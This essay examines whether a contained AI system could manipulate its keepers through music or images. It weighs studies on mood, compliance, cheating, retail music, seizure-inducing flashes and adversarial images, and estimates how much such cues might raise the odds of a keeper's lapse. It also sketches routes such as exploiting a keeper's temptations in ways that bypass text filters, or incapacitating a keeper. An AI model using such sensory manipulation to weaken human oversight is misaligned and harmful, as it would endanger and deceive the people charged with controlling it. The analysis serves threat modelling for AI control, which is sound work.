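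The number of chills that people reported correlated with the dopamine change in the caudate at r = 0.71, but the study had only eight people. In a sample that small, a correlation has to be about that strong to be statistically significant, so any significant correlation would have looked impressive.

The scans also can't show whether the dopamine causes the pleasure. Ferreri and colleagues (2019) tested this with drugs in *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*. Their 27 participants took a different pill in each of three sessions: levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine; risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors; or a placebo. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which pill was being taken. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased people's pleasure in music and their motivation to hear more of it, and risperidone reduced both.

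This is good evidence that dopamine contributes to musical pleasure, but dopamine probably isn't the whole explanation. A drug that blocks opioids stopped chills in a study cited by the 2014 review *Thrills, chills, frissons, and skin orgasms*. *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder* also mentions measurements that showed no change in dopamine after music, even in the nucleus accumbens.

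Ferreri's experiment showed that a drug can change how much people enjoy music. That doesn't mean music itself works like a drug, though people sometimes cite dopamine release as proof that it does. In Salimpoor's experiment, music that thrilled one listener left others fairly indifferent. A contained system therefore couldn't give its keepers chills with one well-made recording. It would need to know what music each of them loves, and even then it could succeed only with those who get chills from music.

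### How large the changes are

Most people who listen to music never get chills from it, so trials of ordinary listening are a better guide to what a song in the office might do. In *Effects of music interventions on stress-related outcomes* (2020), Martina de Witte and colleagues pooled 104 randomised trials of music for stress, with 9,617 participants. Music reduced self-reported stress, such as anxiety and nervousness, by d = 0.545, and bodily signs of stress by less, d = 0.380. The bodily effect was 0.456 for heart rate, 0.343 for blood pressure and 0.349 for hormones such as cortisol.

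To see what a d of 0.5 means, imagine picking one person at random from a group that heard music and one from a group that didn't. If feelings in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, then

P(the listener is the calmer of the two) = Φ(0.5 / √2) = Φ(0.354) ≈ 0.64

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. With no effect, the probability would be 0.50. So the music makes a real difference, but in 36 pairs out of 100 the person who heard no music is still the calmer one. For the bodily measures, at d = 0.38, the listener is calmer in about 61 pairs out of 100.

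These trials tested whether music could calm people, many of them medical patients with good reason to be anxious. Someone overseeing a contained AI on an ordinary day is less anxious, so music has less anxiety to reduce. The trials also don't show how well music can make people angry, reckless or afraid, which might be more useful to a hostile system.

Laboratory experiments do try to push people in both directions. Wu, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Tunes that move us*, had 42 students read short stories about people in need, each accompanied by 30 seconds of happy piano music, sad piano music or white noise. The happy pieces were fast and in major keys, and the sad ones were slow and in minor keys. A computer had synthesised them all, so no performer could add any expression. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated their mood at 3.96 with the happy music and 2.94 with the sad music. Given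 the spread of the ratings, that's a d of about 1.4, far more than in the stress trials. (Each score averages seven ratings, which narrows the spread and makes d look larger.)

A simple formula of tempo and key therefore greatly changed how a group of strangers felt, at least by their own report and for half a minute. This is the best evidence here of what a system could do without knowing its listeners personally.

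The arousal people report doesn't always match their bodily responses. In *Psychophysiological Correlates of Emotion During Music Perception*, participants listened to obscure instrumental pieces and rated how they felt while researchers measured their bodily responses. Breathing rate, skin conductance and one measure of heart rate variability correlated only weakly with reported arousal. In the tempo experiment, listeners rated their arousal much higher during rhythmic music than during the non-rhythmic control piece, but their heart rate had increased only slightly (d = 0.2). Either people feel changes that barely affect their heart rate, or they're partly rating the music instead of their own arousal.

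### Why the averages may be too high

The size of an effect depends on what researchers compare the music with. Wu's students rated their mood at 2.88 with white noise, and happy music improved on that by a d of about 1.5. But compared with their rating of 4.55 before the experiment began, the same music went with a drop in mood of about 0.6. The stories about people in trouble may explain much of the drop. White noise is also an odd neutral condition, since the students found it no more pleasant than the sad music. A trial that compares music with lying in a noisy ward has a similar problem.

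Some experiments combine music with another way of changing mood. Kaiser, Buchner and Bell (2021), in *Positive and negative mood states do not influence cross-modal auditory distraction*, put people in a happy mood by playing them Mozart, Delibes and Bach while they spent nine minutes recalling and writing about the happiest event of their lives. The neutral group heard Holst and Dvořák and wrote about their last trip to the grocery store. This was a sensible method for the researchers, who only wanted to change people's moods. But recalling a happy event can improve mood without music, so the experiment can't show how much the music contributed.

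Participants can also guess what result the researchers want. Someone who hears slow minor-key piano and then has to rate their sadness will know the expected answer. Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics, and they affect self-reports most. Researchers can get around them by measuring something whose connection to mood isn't obvious. Juslin and Västfjäll list experiments in which people who had heard happy music counted from one to ten faster than people who had heard sad music, wrote down numbers more quickly and estimated distances as shorter. Few participants would think to fake these differences, so the feelings were probably real, though perhaps weaker than the ratings suggest.

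Publication bias is harder to correct for. With 20 people in each of two groups, an experiment reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only if the measured d is at least 0.64. Suppose the true effect is 0.2 and journals accept only significant results. Then every published experiment of that size will overestimate the effect at least threefold, and averaging them won't correct the error. The null results on heart rate were published, so the bias isn't that extreme. Still, it's reasonable to treat de Witte's half a standard deviation as on the high side for a healthy person who hears a song they didn't choose.

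### How long the effects last

Juslin and Västfjäll estimate that feelings from music last about 5 to 40 minutes. They therefore prefer to call them emotions and keep the word "mood" for states that last for hours or days.

A manipulative song would therefore have to play during the decision it was meant to influence, or shortly before it. Background music that runs all day would meet this condition, provided that its effect lasted. In the tempo experiment, listeners' hearts were still beating slightly faster at the end of a two-minute piece, and Juslin, Harmat and colleagues suspect the cause is a reflex that doesn't fade much with repetition. But a two-minute piece can't show whether the effect would last a working day, and office workers would probably get used to the music or tire of it.

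A learned association between a song and a feeling can last much longer than the feeling itself, and playing the song again brings the feeling back.

### Who responds, and to what

In *Emotions, Mechanisms, and Individual Differences in Music Listening* (2022), Juslin, Sakka and colleagues drew 72 pieces at random from 12 genres and asked 44 people how the pieces made them feel. Positive emotions were more than twice as strong on average as negative ones, and this held for all but two listeners. Anger, anxiety and disgust came last. Most music evidently doesn't make people angry, though a composer trying to upset listeners might upset them more than these randomly chosen pieces did.

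Individual listeners differed widely. One listener's average happiness score was 0.7 and another's was 2.8, although they heard much the same range of music. Among ten listeners analyzed individually, happiness was linked to a strong rhythm for nine and to personal memories for four. One listener's happiness depended mainly on learned associations.

The researchers also compared two ways of predicting how a piece would make people feel. Measurable features of the sound accounted for 39% of the differences between pieces, while listeners' answers about the mechanisms (whether the music had brought back a memory, for instance) accounted for 72%. The second figure is probably inflated, because the same people rated both the mechanisms and their feelings while listening to the same piece. The gap still makes sense, because the same sound can bring back different memories for different listeners.

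A composer controls only the sound, so the 39% figure is more relevant to a contained system. It describes feelings averaged over many listeners, and predicting one person's reaction is harder. Juslin, Sakka and colleagues cite an earlier study by Daly and colleagues that explained less than 5% of the variation in felt emotion, even using both the sound and recordings of brain activity. A system with three keepers would often mispredict the reaction of at least one.

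People also respond more strongly to music they have chosen and already know, partly because familiar songs come with memories. An AI system's keepers won't have chosen its first song or heard it before, they will have no memories attached to it, and they may not like it. According to *Biological principles for music and mental health*, the response in a listener's nucleus accumbens rises and falls with how much they like the music.

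A few per cent of people have musical anhedonia, which means they get little or no pleasure from music although they hear normally and enjoy other things. A keeper with this condition should be largely safe from songs that manipulate through pleasure, but a sudden loud chord would presumably still make them jump.

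## Whether a change of mood changes what people do

A song that improves a keeper's mood matters for containment only if the keeper then acts differently. Nobody seems to have tested this on people guarding an AI system. The psychologist Naomi Ziv came fairly close in *Music and compliance* (2015), which tested whether pleasant background music makes people more willing to harm a stranger when asked to.

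### A favour at someone else's expense

Jarrett (2015) describes Ziv's two experiments in detail in *Background positive music increases people's willingness to do others harm*. In the first, 120 students, working one at a time, underlined the vowels in a page of text, believing the study was about music and thinking. Some worked in silence. The rest heard James Brown's "I Got You (I Feel Good)"; Elvis Crespo's "Suavemente", which they knew and liked but whose Spanish lyrics they couldn't understand; or "Pink Polyester" by Boston Horns, a cheerful instrumental they didn't know.

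While the music was still playing, the researcher asked for a favour. Another student had come in specially to take part because she needed the course credit, but he didn't feel like seeing her. Would the participant phone her and say that he had left? Of the students who heard music, 65.6% agreed, against 40% of those who had worked in silence. (Nobody had to make the call, because the researcher then pretended to get a message saying that she wasn't coming.)

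In the second experiment, a female assistant recruited 63 volunteers in the student cafeteria. They heard either "Suavemente" or nothing. She told them she had promised her course notes to a classmate who had missed a whole semester through illness, but now that the classmate had come to collect them, she no longer felt like handing them over. When the song was playing, 81.8% agreed to phone the classmate and lie, compared with 33% in silence.

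An odds ratio is a convenient way to compare these results. The odds of an act are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in the other. For the first experiment, that gives

(0.656 / 0.344) / (0.40 / 0.60) ≈ 2.9

and for the second, about 9. Both figures are very uncertain. Pacific Standard's *The Dark Side of Music* puts a quarter of the first group in silence, so the percentages correspond to 59 of 90 students against 12 of 30. In the second experiment, they fit 27 of 33 against 10 of 30. With so few people, the usual 95% range runs from 1.2 to 6.7 for the first ratio and from 2.8 to 29 for the second.

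The larger figures are hard to believe. If one well-known song could raise the share of people who will do a favour from a third to four-fifths, people who work with the radio on would have noticed by now. Small experiments that reach statistical significance also tend to overestimate effects, for the same reason given for the mood studies.

The researcher who asked the favour was in the room and could hear the music, so they knew which condition each participant was in. They might have unintentionally asked more warmly or confidently when "Suavemente" was on, so any difference in how participants responded could have come from the researcher's manner. Playing the same recorded request in both conditions would have ruled this out.

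It's also unclear whether the music made anyone more willing to do *harm*. The lie benefited someone standing in front of the participant and hurt someone who wasn't there, so music might just make people more obliging towards whoever is asking. Ziv could have tested this by asking some participants for a harmless favour, such as picking up a dropped pen.

Accounts of the first experiment differ on how much the choice of song mattered. Jarrett writes that compliance was higher only with the two familiar songs, and Levesque (2015), in *Good music makes us do bad things*, also reports that students agreed more often when the music was familiar. But Pypno-Blajda (2025), in *Does listening to music change peoples’ moral beliefs?*, a doctoral thesis reviewing research on music and morality, writes that the effect appeared only when Ziv analysed all three music groups together. Either way, the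 experiment provides no good evidence that an unfamiliar song makes people more compliant, and the first song from a contained system would be unfamiliar to everybody.

If the music did make people more compliant, it doesn't seem to have done so by changing their mood. Ziv gave participants a mood questionnaire and found no difference between those who had heard music and those who hadn't. She speculated that a familiar, cheerful song makes people who hear it together feel closer, but she didn't measure closeness.

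Ziv called for replications of the studies with more extreme requests, but nobody appears to have published a replication of either study, with those requests or the original ones. Until somebody does, the studies are best treated as a reason to run a larger experiment.

### Sharing money

In *The sound of cooperation*, Kniffin, Yan and colleagues (2016) played music to people in a game where cooperating costs money. In each round, every member of an anonymous group of three received ten tokens, worth real cash, and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The software multiplied the pool by 1.5 and split it equally among the three. Each token put in returned only half a token to the person who gave it, so a player earned the most by keeping everything. But each player would earn 15 tokens if all three gave everything, and only 10 if nobody gave anything.

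In the first experiment, 78 participants played 20 rounds while listening to either cheerful songs, such as "Yellow Submarine" and "Walking on Sunshine", or heavy metal. The cheerful group gave more in all five of the rounds the paper reports, but the difference was statistically significant only in round five (6.1 tokens against 3.8). By the last round, the difference had shrunk to 0.2 tokens (2.5 against 2.3).

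Kniffin and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 188 new participants. They added a group that played in silence and measured everyone's mood on a scale from 4 to 20.

| | Cheerful songs | Silence | Heavy metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given, round 1 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Tokens given, round 5 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Tokens given, round 10 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Tokens given, round 15 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
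| Tokens given, round 20 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Mood before the first round | 14.8 | 14.8 | 13.2 |
| Mood after ten rounds | 14.9 | 14.4 | 12.2 |

People who heard the cheerful songs gave more, but they weren't in a better mood than people who sat in silence. Heavy metal put people in a worse mood, but those listeners gave about as much as the people in silence. Across the experiment, happier people did tend to give more, so mood may be connected with generosity, but it doesn't explain the music's effect. Kniffin and colleagues suggest that rhythm makes people feel in step with one another, which is similar to Ziv's guess about closeness.

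The gap in later rounds is probably larger than the direct effect of the music. Players could see how generous their partners had been, and a group that starts generously tends to stay generous for longer. As the paper acknowledges, only the choices in round one were fully independent. In that round, the gap between cheerful songs and silence was small enough to be chance (t = 1.85). The music may have had a small effect at the start that grew as players reacted to each other. This could also happen in an office, but it would be hard to plan.

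### Offering help

Cheerful music made people more generous in Kniffin's game, but in a study by Wu and colleagues, sad music made students more willing to help. After reading all the stories about people in need and rating their moods, the students saw the stories again in silence and rated their willingness to help from 1 to 7. The averages were 5.75 for stories they had read with sad music, 5.46 for white noise and 5.36 for happy music. The difference between happy music and noise could easily be chance.

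The happy and sad pieces had changed the students' mood by a d of about 1.4 and their willingness to help by about 0.5. If the change in mood caused the change in willingness, its effect on the decision was about a third as large as the change in mood itself. But the students were much less willing to help after white noise than after the sad music, though they found the noise no more pleasant. Something more specific than a low mood must have been involved, perhaps the fit between a sad melody and a story about somebody stranded on a bus without the fare.

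Wu and colleagues also tested the effects of key and tempo separately, in two experiments with 28 students each. When every piece had the same tempo, minor keys made students more willing to help than major keys did (5.89 against 5.53). When the pieces differed in tempo, faster ones raised the students' arousal but barely changed their willingness to help (5.31 for fast music and 5.27 for slow). A fast song may therefore raise a keeper's pulse without changing the keeper's decisions, at least about helping people.

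All these ratings are statements of intent. People can say they would pay a stranger's bus fare without having to pay it, and they often don't do what they say they would.

Pypno-Blajda describes a field experiment by North and colleagues (2004) that measured something closer to action. Two university gyms in Britain played either upbeat chart hits or grating avant-garde computer music. As people left, someone asked them either to sign a petition for a sports charity or to hand out leaflets for it, a much bigger commitment. People who had exercised to the hits were in a better mood and more willing to take leaflets. But the researchers made the leaflet request on a single day, with one kind of music in each gym, so one gym's members may simply have been more helpful than the other's.

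Other studies found no effect. Pypno-Blajda mentions an experiment by Konečni and colleagues in which music that gave people chills had no effect on whether they said they would donate blood. Wu and colleagues cite another in which uplifting music did no better than silence at getting people to make virtual donations. Chills are about the most intense response music produces, so the first result is a reason not to assume that stronger feelings lead to bigger changes in behaviour.

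*Analysis of music exposure interventions for impacting prosocial behaviour* (2023) reviewed 19 studies. Emotion was the most common mechanism linking music to helping, but many of the studies described their methods in too little detail for the reviewers to say much about what had worked.

### Cheating and moral rules

Keepers mostly have to be honest and follow rules, which experiments on cheating test more directly than experiments on generosity. In *Music As a Sacred Cue?*, Lang, Mitkidis and colleagues (2016) tested whether religious music makes people more honest. They played 232 people in Mauritius, the Czech Republic and the United States two minutes of religious instrumental music, similar secular music or white noise. Participants then had 15 seconds to find two numbers that added up to ten in each of 20 grids, and were paid for each grid they said they had solved.

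Most of the grids were too hard to solve in the time allowed. An honest participant would solve about five, so the researchers counted any claims above that as cheating. To encourage cheating, they left a sheet in view that suggested an earlier participant had solved eight.

People cheated by 30% after religious music, 32% after secular music and 35% after white noise, where 100% means claiming all 15 of the remaining grids. These differences were too small to distinguish from chance. In Mauritius, the figures were 37%, 47% and 50%, and the differences just reached statistical significance. In the other two countries, religious music had no detectable effect, and American participants cheated slightly more after it than after the secular piece.

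In the combined data, religious music was associated with less cheating among more religious people, and the Mauritians were the most religious of the three groups. But the association wasn't significant within any single country, and Lang and colleagues accept that the Mauritian result could be a false positive. Nichols, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating and extending the effects of auditory religious cues on dishonest behavior*, repeated the test with 408 participants in the Czech Republic, Japan and the United States. Pypno-Blajda discusses their study under the title "More Honest in Religious Organizations", which again suggests the effect depends on what the music means to the listener.

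The amount participants cheated did not detectably depend on how positive, negative, fast or powerful they found the music. If cheerful music made people less moral in general, this experiment should have had some chance of showing it, though the music stopped before the grids began and the effect might have worn off.

Pypno-Blajda also describes three experiments by Gawronski and colleagues (2018) on moral dilemmas. The dilemmas let the researchers estimate separately how much people's answers depended on an act's consequences and on whether a moral rule forbade it. In the first experiment, with 249 people, those who heard Mozart's "Eine kleine Nachtmusik" were happier than those who heard a neutral piece, and gave less weight to the rules. In the other two experiments, sad music (243 people) and angry music (240 people) had no effect on people's answers.

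This result should interest keepers more than the studies of helping do, because a keeper's job is to follow a rule even when breaking it looks harmless. It's also one of the few cases in which mood and judgement changed together. But the participants answered questions about imaginary situations, and someone willing to break a rule in a questionnaire might still refuse to type in a real password.

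### Gambling and shopping

Pacific Standard describes a gambling experiment by Marja-Liisa Halko and Markku Kaustia with 23 Finnish teenagers. Each teenager named four favourite songs and four they particularly disliked. A week later, they were offered a series of bets, such as an even chance of winning €1.50 or losing €1.20, and had five seconds to accept or refuse each one. They accepted 54.1% of the bets with their favourite music playing, 51.4% in silence and 47.4% with music they disliked.

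The odds ratio for favourite music against silence is about 1.1, much smaller than in either of Ziv's experiments. Each teenager faced 256 bets under all three conditions, so differences between people are less likely to distort the comparison, though 23 teenagers is still a very small sample. Even though the researchers had asked the teenagers directly which songs they loved, the music changed fewer than three decisions in a hundred.

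Studies in shops have much larger samples, and the customers spend their own money. In classic work from the 1980s, Ronald Milliman reported that businesses sold more when the background music was slow, possibly because people linger. *It is all in the mix* (Knoferle, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2011), a field experiment, found that the effect of tempo on sales depended on whether the music was in a major or a minor key. *Effects of music in service environments* (Herrington, 1996), a supermarket study, found no effect of tempo or volume, but how much shoppers liked the music influenced how long they stayed and how much they spent.

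Two summaries of the newest research on tempo differ on how strong the effect is. According to VU Amsterdam's *The right music increases sales and improves customer experience* (2026), slower music in 140 Dutch shops led to more purchases and higher spending by regular customers. BumaStemra's *Music Proves Its Value* (2026), about the same research programme, gives the number of shops as 149 and describes "only a limited positive effect" on sales to loyalty-card holders. BumaStemra collects royalties for musicians and would benefit if shops believed that music increases sales, so its more modest description is probably more reliable.

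The clearest recent field result comes from supermarkets in Stockholm. The University of Bath's *In-store music makes supermarket shoppers spend more* (2023) reports on experiments covering about 150,000 shopping trips. Music raised spending by more than 10% from Monday to Thursday, but had no such effect at weekends and may even have reduced spending then. Popular songs with vocals worked no better than elevator music. The researchers think that people are mentally tired during the week, and that pleasant music lifts their mood, so they check their purchases less carefully. If that's right, a tired keeper would be easier to influence than a rested one, though spending more on groceries isn't much like ignoring a security procedure.

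Reviews of many studies suggest that music affects customers, but that the effects vary a lot. *Setting the tone with the tune* combined 148 results from 32 studies of music in shops and similar places and found small-to-moderate effects. *A meta-analysis of the effects of music in tourism and hospitality settings* (Trompeta, Karantinou and colleagues, 2022) combined 209 results from 56 studies that had often contradicted each other. It found that the kind of music mattered more than whether any was playing, and that customers' preferences mattered much more than physical features such as tempo and volume. This agrees with Herrington, and it makes manipulation harder for a system that can control a song's tempo exactly but has to guess whether anybody will like it.

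Some of the published evidence may be weaker than it looks. Pypno-Blajda describes a series of experiments by Huang and Labroo (2020) in which electronically raising the pitch of music led people to choose healthier food. The journal has since flagged missing data and changes in the numbers of experiments, participants and results. Pypno-Blajda treats the series as inspiration for further research.

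### What the ratios would mean for a keeper

Suppose a keeper receives requests that a rule forbids, and gives in once in every 1,000. If music multiplied the odds by the same ratio as in Ziv's first experiment, the new odds would be

2.9 × (0.001 / 0.999) ≈ 0.0029

or about 3 in 1,000. With the ratio of 9 from the second experiment, the keeper would give in about 9 times in 1,000.

Adding the difference in percentages to the keeper's rate instead would be a mistake. Compliance in the first experiment rose by about 26 percentage points, and that would have the keeper giving in to more than a quarter of forbidden requests because of a pop song. An odds ratio avoids this absurd result, but it doesn't necessarily stay the same when the starting rate changes.

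For example, suppose a person's reluctance varies between occasions along a bell curve, and music lowers it by a fixed amount. In the first experiment, going from 40% to 65.6% takes a shift of about 0.66 standard deviations. The same shift would raise the keeper's chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 7 in 1,000. The second experiment's shift of 1.34 standard deviations would raise it to about 40 in 1,000. Both methods reproduce Ziv's results exactly, but their estimates for the keeper differ by a factor of two to four because the data don't show how music affects rare acts.

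There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect than either method predicts. A third or more of Ziv's participants said yes even without music, so many of the others were probably close to agreeing and a slight push could have been enough. No rule forbade the call, nobody had trained them to refuse, and they had a few seconds to decide while the person asking looked at them. A trained keeper with a firm rule, such as "never connect this computer to the network", may not weigh up the request, and then a good mood would be very unlikely to change the decision.

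Rules still leave keepers to judge some things, such as whether an output looks odd enough to report or whether they have read a long file carefully enough. People are much less consistent about these choices, and they don't necessarily notice when they've been careless. A keeper who skims one file in five might be more like Ziv's students than like someone refusing to hand over a password. At an odds ratio of 2.9, that keeper would skim about two files in five.

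The number of occasions matters as well. Suppose that a single lapse is enough to release the system, and that the keeper faces 100 forbidden requests. Without music, the chance of at least one lapse is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

With music, the chance rises to about 25% at the first ratio and 59% at the second, which is a serious difference. After 5,000 requests, however, it is above 99% even without music. An arrangement that depends on one person saying no thousands of times will eventually fail with or without music, and its designers should worry about that dependence first.

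If a million people each faced one such request, about 1,000 would give in without music and about 2,900 with it at the first ratio. At the odds ratio of 1.1 from the gambling experiment, roughly 100 more people would give in with music than without it. A study the size of Ziv's could not detect an effect that small, so the lack of firm laboratory evidence doesn't rule it out.

### Raising a rate or choosing an act

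In nearly all these experiments, people learned what they could do from something other than the music. Ziv's researcher asked participants to phone a sick classmate and lie to her, and nobody who heard "Suavemente" did so without being asked. Kniffin's players saw a box for their tokens, and the Finnish teenagers saw a bet to accept or refuse. At most, the music changed how many people did these things.

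Music with the right associations can do slightly more than that. In the 1990s, Adrian North and colleagues alternated French accordion music and German brass-band music beside a supermarket wine display. French wine outsold German by about five bottles to one when French music played, and German outsold French by about two to one when German music played. The odds ratio is about 10, but it is based on fewer than a hundred bottles. The music affected which of two options people chose. The religious music in Mauritius may have worked in the same way, by reminding people of a place where they were expected to be honest.

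Arousal can apparently also favour one option over another. *Sounds like a healthy retail atmospheric strategy* (2019) reports field and laboratory experiments in which quiet music relaxed people and led them to buy healthier food, while loud music excited them and led to unhealthy choices. These effects are limited to choices among the products on sale. French music may lead someone choosing a bottle to buy French wine, but it can't instruct them to leave the shop's back door unlocked.

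A contained system trying to get a keeper to do something specific would therefore need the idea to come from somewhere else. It could put the request in writing, but a text filter could detect it. It could wait for a person to make the request, as Ziv's researcher did. Or it could rely on a temptation the keeper already has, such as skipping the last check on a Friday afternoon. This last option is the most worrying because it involves no message to intercept, but the system would have to know that the temptation exists and which music makes giving in more likely. The evidence gives little guidance on which music to choose. Cheerful songs made people more generous in one experiment and less attached to moral rules in another, while sad music made people kinder in a third.

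If music makes people more agreeable towards whoever is asking, it makes them more likely to agree to any request they get while it's playing. A keeper would be more likely to agree to skip a check if one colleague suggested it, but also to do the check twice if another colleague suggested that.

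## What pictures can do to a viewer without words

In most of the music experiments, someone else had to suggest the act, and the song at most made people more likely to go along with it. Some pictures affect the body much more directly. A flashing image can trigger epileptic seizures in some people, whether or not they like it or trust whoever made it. This is the closest real case to the harmful pattern that people imagine a contained AI system showing to the people guarding it.

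### Flashing images and seizures

On December 16, 1997, Japanese television broadcast an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* with several scenes of flashing light. According to *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy*, 685 children had seizures. In 1993, three people in Britain had seizures during a television commercial. Both countries drew up guidelines to make broadcasts safer.

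People who react this way have photosensitive epilepsy. Their brains are unusually excitable, and a seizure can start when flashing stimulates enough cells in the visual cortex at once. A picture that fills more of the view stimulates more cells, so size and distance matter. In a small experiment included in the review *Photo-Dependent Reflex Seizures*, a large television was more likely to affect patients than a small one at the same distance. Most patients are sensitive to between 10 and 30 flashes a second, according to *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof‐of‐principle trials*. Some striped patterns can also provoke seizures without flashing, as Fisher, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) warn architects in *Visually-provoked seizures*.

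The usual estimate is that 1 person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy. *Seizure triggered by flicker electroretinogram in a patient* gives that figure only for ages 5 to 24, and 1 in 10,000 for the whole population. More people show abnormal brain activity when a doctor flashes lights at them. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* estimates that 0.3% to 8% of people do, but not all of them have epilepsy. Some people don't know they are susceptible until something triggers a seizure. For one patient, it was an eye test that flashed 30 times a second.

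With three keepers, the chance that at least one has photosensitive epilepsy is

1 − (3,999 / 4,000)³ ≈ 0.00075

or about 1 in 1,300. Among a million viewers, about 250 would have it.

Flashing can also cause migraines and disturbed vision, but it can't make anyone type a password or approve a request. A system could conceivably use it to incapacitate a keeper, though the keeper's colleagues would presumably stop the video and call for help, and the system would still need a way to exploit the confusion.

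Flashing is also easy to detect. Software can measure how often the screen changes brightness and how much of it changes, and some countries require broadcasters to check their material for flashing. A common limit is three flashes a second. *IPS Interest in the EEG of Patients after a Single Epileptic Seizure* cites an estimate that only 3% of photosensitive people react to one to three flashes a second. In the study's own small group, 38% reacted to two a second, perhaps because they were also breathing fast and deeply as part of the test. The limit therefore removes most of the danger, but probably not all.

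Rules on flashing written for television and video games don't properly cover light-up toys. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* (Gasparini, Dainelli and colleagues, 2025) describes two girls, aged 9 and 10, who had seizures set off by a popular toy pen. Keepers who check only the words in a video would miss flashing altogether, but a very simple program could detect it.

### How to compute an adversarial image

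A picture might also affect people by making them see something that isn't there. Research on this began with image classifiers, which are neural networks that take in a picture's colour values and give a probability for each category they know, such as "cat" or "dog". An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly, by computation, so that a machine or a person misjudges it.

Suppose that a classifier correctly recognises a photograph of a cat. For every colour value in the photograph, software can calculate whether a slight increase or decrease would make "dog" more probable. It nudges all the values in the helpful direction, recalculates and repeats. To keep the photograph looking much the same, the maker sets a limit, ε, on how far any value may move on its scale of 0 to 255. In symbols, the software looks for the picture X′ that minimises

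−log P(dog | X′), with |X′ᵢ − Xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

where X is the original photograph. A small picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the classifier's answer. The classifier may then report a dog with great confidence, while a person sees a slightly grainy cat.

Nobody can do this calculation for a person, because it requires knowing how the brain's response would change with each colour value. But pictures that fool one network often fool others that the maker never had access to. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such pictures also fool people.

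### What people see in altered pictures

Elsayed's team added a stage to ten networks to blur pictures roughly as the eye does, then designed each alteration to fool all ten at once. They used an ε of 32, an eighth of the full range, which viewers could notice. They showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

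Any speckling makes a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also tested pictures with the same speckling flipped upside down. People made more mistakes when the speckling was the right way up. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), who include several of the same researchers, put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane that the software had altered towards "dog". They chose the intended answer more than half the time, but the bias was clear only when they answered quickly. People with unlimited time to look were generally not fooled.

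In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed 200 people 48 strange images that a network had labelled as familiar objects, including a golden blob that it called a bagel. Asked which of two labels was the network's and which was random, people were right 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. Seven more experiments, with other images and tasks, also found agreement between people and machines. This suggests that the networks were responding to something people can see as well. But a person can guess that a network would call the blob a bagel without mistaking it for one.

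In their own experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller alterations, with an ε between 2 and 16. They showed two almost identical versions of one photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, though the photograph might not contain one. In three experiments with 389, 396 and 389 people, participants chose the version that the software had made more like whatever the question named about 53% to 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. This is an odds ratio of roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

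So people can be sensitive to changes that look like meaningless noise, even when they have plenty of time. But these experiments deliberately gave them no other basis for their answers. If a photograph clearly shows a vase, people will call it a vase whichever version they see.

The effect may carry over from networks to people partly because the noise contains a faint drawing. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, averaged the alterations that 270 networks produced for the same photograph. Most of the noise cancelled out and left recognisable shapes, such as the outline of a shark. People shown only the averaged alteration named the object in the original photograph 80.7% of the time, against 5% by chance. If this explanation is right, an adversarial image influences people much as an ordinary picture does,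 but very weakly.

### Stronger alterations and their limits

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) got far larger effects in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They used robust networks, which are trained on adversarial images so that small changes are less likely to fool them. Fooling such a network requires changes that look more meaningful to people.

The researchers recruited 119 people, showed them each picture for a fifth of a second and asked them to pick one of nine animal categories. At the alteration strength they focused on, about 90% of answers did not name the original animal. When the alterations were designed to suggest a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Equally strong alterations made with ordinary networks had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time between a tenth and eight tenths of a second made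 little difference to how often people failed to name the original animal.

By one measure, the software changed the pictures surprisingly little. The total change was the same as shifting every colour value by about 8% of its range, which is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two unrelated photographs. But it's debatable whether the viewers were wrong. If most people see a dog when they look at an altered picture of a cat, it may simply have become a picture of a dog, a change an illustrator can make with a few strokes of a pen.

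In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested how well robust networks predict what people see, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They compared four such networks two at a time, searching for pictures that the two would confidently label differently, such as a lion and a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008 pictures. The networks matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

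The average had to be about 50%, because whichever label a person chose, exactly one of the two competing networks agreed. The result shows only that none of the four networks was noticeably closer to human judgement than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that the researchers hadn't used to make the pictures. These matched people's answers 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time. A contained system that designed pictures using a network like these as a stand-in for its keeper would sometimes exploit the network's peculiarities instead of the keeper's.

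### Steering brain cells in monkeys

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, made nearly invisible changes to photographs to activate chosen groups of brain cells in three macaques. One target group fired between 54 and 294 times a second in response to ordinary photographs and averaged 514 in response to the altered ones. In tests with more complicated targets, the intended change was about two and a half times as large as the side effects on the other cells.

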